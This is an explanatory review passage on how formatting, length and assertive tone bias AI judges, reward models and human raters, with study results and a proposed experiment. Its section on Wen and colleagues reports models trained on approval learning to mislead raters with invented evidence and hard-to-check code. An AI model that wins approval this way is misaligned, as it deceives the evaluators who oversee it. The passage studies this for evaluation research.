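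*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the formatting of winning and losing answers in existing data. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6 per cent of the answers people preferred contained bold type, compared with 4.5 per cent of those they rejected. Lists appeared in 38.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 31.7 per cent of the rejected ones. GPT-4 showed a stronger preference for bold type in a different collection, where 42.8 per cent of the answers it preferred contained bold type, compared with 16.8 per cent of the others.

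They then took answers with a particular format, removed it, and asked each judge or reward model to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often each one chose the formatted version, where 50 per cent means no preference.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
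| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

Differences in content can't explain most of these preferences because the rest of the answer stayed the same, though removing a link also removes information. All four strongly preferred bold, but they disagreed about emojis. FsfairX preferred answers without emojis, which matches its training data, where preferred answers contained slightly fewer emojis than rejected ones. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may be why it had no preference about lists, but it still chose bold almost every time.

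Zhang and colleagues didn't show these edited pairs to people. Their evidence on human raters comes from votes between different answers, so it has the same weaknesses as the arena studies.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a small test of both. An AI model answered 50 questions in Markdown and again in plain prose with the same content, and five AI judges compared each pair in both orders. Each score below is the share of pairs in which a judge chose one version minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the former. The second column comes from other pairs, in which one answer repeated the other with extra padding.

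| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

In this study, the judges' preference for the first position was at most 0.04, although earlier researchers had reported that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. Only three of the five judges tended to favour longer answers, a bias that earlier researchers had also reported. When Soumik cut a good answer to about 40 per cent of its length, all five judges usually recognised that the full version was better.

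The finding about position is weaker than it looks because the judges compared two identical answers, which they could simply call a tie. When the answers differed, swapping their order often changed the verdict. Soumik counted those pairs as ties, which raised GPT-4o's ties from 4 per cent to 21 per cent. Some of those changes may be random, but a judge can hardly be reliable if its verdict depends on the order.

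To test whether people also prefer Markdown, two people compared 30 of the Markdown and plain pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased, and aren't just recognising that Markdown is easier to read. But he was one of the two people, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and the margin of error on the 57 per cent is about 13 points either way. The result is consistent with anything from no human preference for Markdown to a fairly strong one.

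The preference also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for maths, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini only a mild one. Structure helps a reader follow a calculation more than a story, so some of the judges' preference may be reasonable. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### From a small bias to a habit

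Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model score formatted answers higher. They removed answers containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format.

With no added pairs, the reward model chose answers with lists 51 per cent of the time. Adding pairs equal to 0.14 per cent of the data raised that to 71.5 per cent, and adding 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5 per cent. For bold, adding 0.7 per cent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500. Reward models can learn such a preference quickly because formatting is much easier to detect than sound reasoning.

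The next step is to train a chatbot on the reward model's scores. The usual methods reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for moving too far from where it started. If two kinds of answer are equally good and one gets a bonus, the standard formula for the best possible outcome of such training is

new odds of the favoured kind = old odds × e^(bonus / penalty)

Suppose that a chatbot uses bold in 20 per cent of its answers and the reward model gives bold a bonus of 0.25. This bonus is about the size of the length coefficient in Chatbot Arena and would, on its own, win 56 per cent of votes. With a penalty weight of 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues used in one of their training methods, the odds that an answer uses bold would rise from 0.25 to about 3, or 75 per cent of answers. Training usually stops short of that limit, but the calculation shows how a slight preference for bold in each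 comparison can lead the finished model to use it in most of its answers.

In the experiments, a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of bold and lists used even more after training, including with the reward model that had been given no biased pairs. The bias grew faster when the chatbot kept producing new answers for the reward model to score during training. After one round on 20,000 questions, a chatbot trained this way was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 questions without producing new answers.

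Deleting every preference pair with bold or lists is a poor way to reduce formatting bias. In one test, it removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. Training the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one that captures the effect of formatting, worked better. It cut the model's preference for bold from 89 to 54.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy on a standard test.

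Testing whether a reward model judges by appearance requires answers in which style and correctness conflict. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, with each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. A reward model that goes by appearance will do well when the correct answer is the fancier one and badly when the incorrect answer is. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real votes from Arena in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times longer than the one they chose and had at least as much formatting. A reward model should be able to predict when people will choose the plainer answer.

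### Is a preference for formatting a mistake?

Style control removes whatever is correlated with length and formatting, including real quality. A model that explains its reasoning will write longer answers, and may also be right more often. LMSYS raised this problem in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher raw ratings used more formatting, but their data can't show whether voters rewarded the formatting or good models format more.

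They then checked whether style control makes the ranking agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. For 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and controlling for length and wording as well lowered it to 0.635. Controlling for formatting alone also slightly lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks. None of these differences was statistically clear, and none suggests that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

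Formatting can also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average. A rater can reasonably prefer an answer because its headings help her find the right step in a recipe, but she is making a mistake if the headings lead her to choose a recipe that doesn't work. Her vote alone can't show which happened.

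Showing people the same answer with and without formatting could settle much of this. The edited pairs do this for AI judges, but the only human test among these studies had two participants. The arena figures are therefore best taken as rough estimates of how often raters choose formatted answers, not of how much the formatting itself affects their choices.

Votes also don't record how sure the rater was. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 60 choose the first. Each person might lean slightly towards it, with a 60% chance of choosing it, or 20 might be certain while the other 80 choose at random and split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result in both cases.

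Style control also assumes in advance that polish works as a push. Each style term adds the same amount to the log odds whether the answer is good or bad. If polish instead made raters trust their own thoughts more, the better answer should win more often when both answers are polished. Researchers could test for this with one more term:

log odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) × (1 + h × p) + g × z

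p is the average polish of the two answers, and h is above zero if polish makes raters follow their view of the content more closely. None of the arena analyses above includes such a term, although the votes needed to estimate it already exist. A positive h wouldn't prove that confidence was responsible, because clear formatting could also make differences between two answers easier to see. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask raters how sure they were.

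## Does polish make raters surer of wrong AI answers?

A vote between two answers records which one a rater preferred, not whether she thought it correct or how sure she was. She might choose the clearer of two explanations of a tax rule while suspecting that one of its figures is wrong. To find out whether polish hides errors, researchers need to measure the rater's preference, her verdict on whether the answer is correct, and her confidence in that verdict.

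Confidence can mean how likely a rater thinks an answer is to be correct, or how sure she is of her own verdict. Rating the likelihood from 0 to 100 captures some of both. A rating of 95 means she firmly accepts the answer, 5 means she rejects it just as firmly, and 50 means she can't tell. If polish pushes raters directly toward approval, it should raise ratings across the scale, but if it makes them more confident in their thoughts, it should move ratings away from 50 in both directions.

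### Same accuracy, more accepted errors

Accuracy, the share of a rater's verdicts that are right, can also hide the effect of polish. In an invented example, a rater judges 100 plain answers and 100 polished ones, and 60 answers in each set are correct.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she accepts (of 60) | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (of 40) | 12 | 20 |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 74 |
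| Discernment | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Response bias | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Her accuracy hardly moves, because the six extra correct answers she accepts nearly make up for the eight extra wrong ones. The last two rows separate what changed from what didn't. Signal detection theory calculates them from H, the share of correct answers she accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers she accepts:

- discernment = z(H) − z(F)
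- response bias = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.3) is −0.524. For the plain answers, discernment is 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37, and response bias is half of 0.842 − 0.524, or 0.16. Zero discernment means a rater can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, and zero response bias means a rater is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one.

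Polish barely changes this rater's discernment but raises her response bias by 0.48, about three times as much as related photos did in the trivia experiments. Wrong answers make up 20 per cent of the plain answers she accepts and 27 per cent of the polished answers she accepts.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers are wrong. If only 5 in every 100 were wrong, and she accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before, polish would raise her accuracy from 79.5 to 88 per cent. A company that tested its raters mostly on correct answers would conclude that polish made them better judges, even though it had made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

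### Errors that raters overlook

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Then 377 crowd workers and 20 experts compared pairs of answers and judged which was better. The researchers turned these votes into ratings that start at 1,000, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that raters will prefer the higher-rated answer.

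| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 100 words, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated answers with major errors, one of which recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, 55 points above short correct answers. That gap implies the answers with major errors would win 58 per cent of comparisons between the two. Based on experts' ratings, they would win only 31 per cent.

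The crowd responded to length and grammar about as strongly as the experts did, but only a quarter as strongly to major factual errors. Grammar mistakes lowered an answer's rating by 76 points with the crowd and 54 with the experts, and halving the length lowered it by 121 and 133. Major factual errors lowered it by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. Crowd workers and experts agreed little more often than chance, and random voting would pull all the crowd's ratings toward 1,000. But that noise should shrink every gap by about the same proportion, so it should not by itself explain why the crowd's response was so much weaker only for factual errors.

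The grammar mistakes are a reasonable stand-in for a lack of polish, because they make the wording worse while leaving the claims roughly the same. But Wu and Aji did not plant factual errors in the ungrammatical answers, so their ratings can't show whether fluent English hides errors. They also asked only for preferences, so a crowd worker who noticed the coffee advice could still have preferred the fuller answer. Their experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not necessarily know the subject of each question. The experts also judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are less precise than the crowd's.

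People with relevant knowledge and the means to check also miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 12 programmers questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For each question, the programmers rated the correctness of two answers, one from the free version of ChatGPT and one written by a person. They could search the web and run code, but not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39 per cent of the time and preferred its answers 35 per cent of the time, though overall they rated the human answers as more correct.

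Kabir and colleagues gave both answers the same font and code format, so visual formatting can't explain the oversights. They did not equalise length or tone, and in a larger sample ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens against 214 for the human ones. Programmers who had preferred a wrong answer said it was comprehensive and well written, though people don't always know why they chose something. The 39 per cent figure is imprecise. The programmers got through about five of the eight questions each, and ChatGPT had answered five of the eight wrongly, which leaves fewer than 40 chances to overlook an error. If those were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way. The researchers asked how confident the programmers were about which answer they preferred and which they thought ChatGPT had written, but not about whether an answer was correct.

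### Longer and more assertive answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring whether the way an answer is presented makes people surer of it, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose multiple-choice academic questions and trivia questions so that the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

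In the main experiment, 179 people saw nine kinds of AI response. The answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), with a short one (24 to 34 words) or alone, and each version was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Combining every length with every tone let the researchers separate the effects of the two.

People trusted answers more when the model sounded surer. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and answers with short explanations more than those with none (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

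The extra words did not help people judge the answers. The researchers measured discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The result was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, it was still only about 59 or 60 per cent. That corresponds to roughly 0.3 on the scale where the invented rater scored 1.37.

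Length therefore seems to have affected mainly response bias. But the participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects. When they gave their own answers in that part of the study, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Raters who know so little can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so polish could hardly improve or damage that ability.

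Longer explanations also differ in more than polish, because they contain more reasons. A plausible case for a wrong answer may give people more favourable thoughts about it without making them surer of each thought. Greater thought confidence could also have raised the average rating if most participants were already inclined to accept the answers. The spread of the ratings would help to show whether it did.

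Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave several models requests such as summarising an article, along with a hidden instruction to sound either assertive or uncertain. Crowd workers, who were allowed to look things up, then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many really had errors.

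| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive and knowledgeable | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers were right and their sample was typical, the crowd caught at most about 57 per cent of the faulty answers in the uncertain group and 9 per cent in the assertive group. The sample had only about 60 answers per instruction before the researchers excluded refusals, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could be due to chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is much harder to explain by chance.

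Hosking and colleagues held the requests and models fixed, but not the content of the answers. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers marked whether an error was present, but not how sure they were.

The same experiment varied vocabulary, from words suitable for a child to technical language. Simple answers should be easier to process, but crowd workers marked errors in 5.1 per cent of them and 4.4 per cent of the complex ones, which is not a reliable difference. Tone affected judged correctness more clearly than reading difficulty did. This is some evidence that easy wording alone doesn't make an AI answer seem true, although a complex answer may gain as much from sounding expert as it loses from being hard to read.

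Another of their tests suggests how a general impression of an answer could affect judgments of its correctness. To check that crowd workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. If their bad impression of the answer made it seem less accurate, a good impression may also make an answer seem more accurate.

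### Answers trained to win approval

In these experiments, researchers changed how answers were presented. Training can change this too, because a model rewarded for raters' approval may learn whatever wins it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models before and after training on rewards that imitated human judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The other wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each one.

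Training hardly improved the models' answers, but people accepted more of them. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers and how many of their verdicts were mistaken overall.

| Task and source of rewards | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
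| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

A greater readiness to accept answers may not explain all of this. If half the answers in the first row were wrong, a person who accepted every one would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. An error rate of 58.5 per cent would be worse than that, so people must also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

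Wen and colleagues also asked people to rate the chance that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. After the model's training, readers accepted more wrong answers about the passages, with full confidence, while the students accepted more faulty programs at 75 per cent. The researchers advise caution because the payments discouraged people from choosing 50 per cent, so the figures aren't true probabilities. Full confidence in a wrong answer doesn't favour either account, because both predict it in people who missed the fault.

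Training changed far more than polish. The arguments about passages became more consistent and supported wrong answers with better chosen or more convincingly invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate, labelled parts, but people accepted more of the faulty ones. In one example, the untrained model had divided its program clearly enough for a reader to find the mistake. The students couldn't follow the trained model's code, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. They spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Code that was easier to read would have helped them find errors, and the extra difficulty did not make them more accurate.

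Other researchers dispute how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained what the model needed to find the answer. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no sign of the original problem.

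They did not repeat the human study. Their criticism greatly weakens Wen and colleagues' main claim, that ordinary training produces misleading answers. It has less effect on the narrower finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model than from another version of it, because that finding doesn't depend on why the trained model argued as it did.

### Surer of right and wrong verdicts alike

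A few studies have asked people how sure they were of their own judgment, which is closer to thought confidence but not the same.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with help such as retrieved passages or an AI's explanation. Unaided people had little confidence. People with help were generally confident, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether their judgments were right or wrong. People who read only an explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, in both their right and wrong judgments.

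*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Practice may explain part of the rise, since the explanations came in the second phase. Predicting a model's behaviour is also a different task from judging whether its answer is right.

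These results look like amplification, because people became surer whether or not they were right. But explanations and passages, unlike polish, give people new information, which is a sensible reason to feel surer even if it turns out not to help.

The style of an explanation may matter less than its presence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four conditions across two prediction tasks. Confidence tracked accuracy better in one task than in the other, but there was no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed the link between them. People could still become more confident across the board without weakening that link much.

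The experiments on length and tone are better evidence of a push toward favoring the answer than of greater thought confidence, because people gave longer and more assertive answers more credit without getting better at telling which were correct. They don't rule out greater thought confidence, because none of them recorded people's thoughts about an answer and then checked whether those thoughts influenced their judgment more when the answer was longer or more assertive.

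### The experiment that would separate them

A limited search found no experiment that varied only the formatting of correct and wrong AI answers and asked people both to judge the answers and to say how sure they were. In February 2026, *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models format their answers, still listed user studies of readability and trust as future work.

Such an experiment could use a few dozen questions with known answers. For each one, researchers would write a correct answer and a version with one false claim, then present both as plain paragraphs and with headings, lists and bold type. The plain and formatted versions would use the same words, including those in the headings, so only the layout would differ. Each rater would see one of these four versions for each question. Using dozens of questions would keep a few odd answers from deciding the result, as odd items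 could in the study with 16 names.

The most informative raters are those who have noticed an error, but researchers can't simply compare them with the rest, because the layout may affect who notices. They could instead give a randomly chosen half of the raters a short fact sheet that contradicts the false claim. This would control the direction of raters' thoughts, much as early studies did by telling people to argue for or against exams, instead of leaving it to raters' prior knowledge.

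Raters would then list their thoughts about the answer, rate how much they trusted those thoughts, and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. If polish directly makes answers more believable, it should raise the estimates for wrong answers with and without the fact sheet. If it raises thought confidence, it should lower those estimates among raters with the fact sheet and raise them among the rest. Trust in the listed thoughts should then rise in both groups.

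The study need not be very large. Suppose polish lowered informed raters' estimates for a wrong answer by 15 points out of 100 and raised uninformed raters' estimates by 9, a difference of 24 points. If estimates had a standard deviation of 30, about 200 raters who each judged one wrong answer would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 800. Fewer raters would be needed in either case if each judged many answers. Some raters should see only polished answers and others only plain ones, because in the trivia experiments the effect of photos depended on the same people seeing claims with and without them.

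### What might help raters

Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, so that good writing could not make up for a mistake. This made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge of accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings. Even on accuracy alone, crowd workers gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which means they would prefer the correct answer only slightly more than half the time. Separate scores can't help a rater who hasn't found the error. Experts did find most errors, but they cost more and are harder to recruit in large numbers.

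Hosking and colleagues had some raters check each answer against a list of error types before giving it an overall score, while others only gave a score. The first group's scores matched the marked errors more closely. But its scores were compared with errors the same raters had marked, while the second group's were compared with errors marked by other people. Some of the closer match may come from raters being consistent with themselves.

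Even with time, tools to run the programs and higher pay for correct verdicts, the students in Wen and colleagues' study still accepted 48 per cent of the trained model's faulty programs. Because all the students had the same tools and bonuses, the study can't show how much worse they would have done without them.

The most promising result comes from changing what the model tells the rater. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the models' internal probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while people who read the ordinary explanations did so about 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The researchers simulated a model that says "I am not sure" only when its internal probability is low, by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match that probability. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth,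 and people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better, perhaps because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell anyone which of the other options is right. The method also depends on the model's internal probabilities being a fair guide to when it is wrong.

Stripping the formatting from answers before raters see them would remove any effect of layout, whichever process causes it. None of the studies above compared raters who saw the same answers with and without formatting, so they don't show how much this would help. In the invented example, the rater would accept eight fewer wrong answers but reject six more correct ones. That would reduce the total harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than three quarters as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study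 also missed many errors when both answers looked the same, so length and wording would still need attention.

A warning about formatting would instead rely on raters to correct for the effect themselves. If polish had only shifted the invented rater's response bias, and the warning led her to correct by exactly the right amount, she would accept about 13 errors and 47 correct answers, close to her results with plain answers. Real raters might overcorrect, though.

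Having raters check claims one at a time could do more, because it might raise discernment as well as lower response bias. Raters would look at every claim, including those the layout would have led them to skip, and a good overall impression would be less likely to influence each judgment. But a rater who can't look a claim up would be judging isolated statements she knows little about, much like the participants in the trivia experiments, where even the colour of the print slightly affected judgments.
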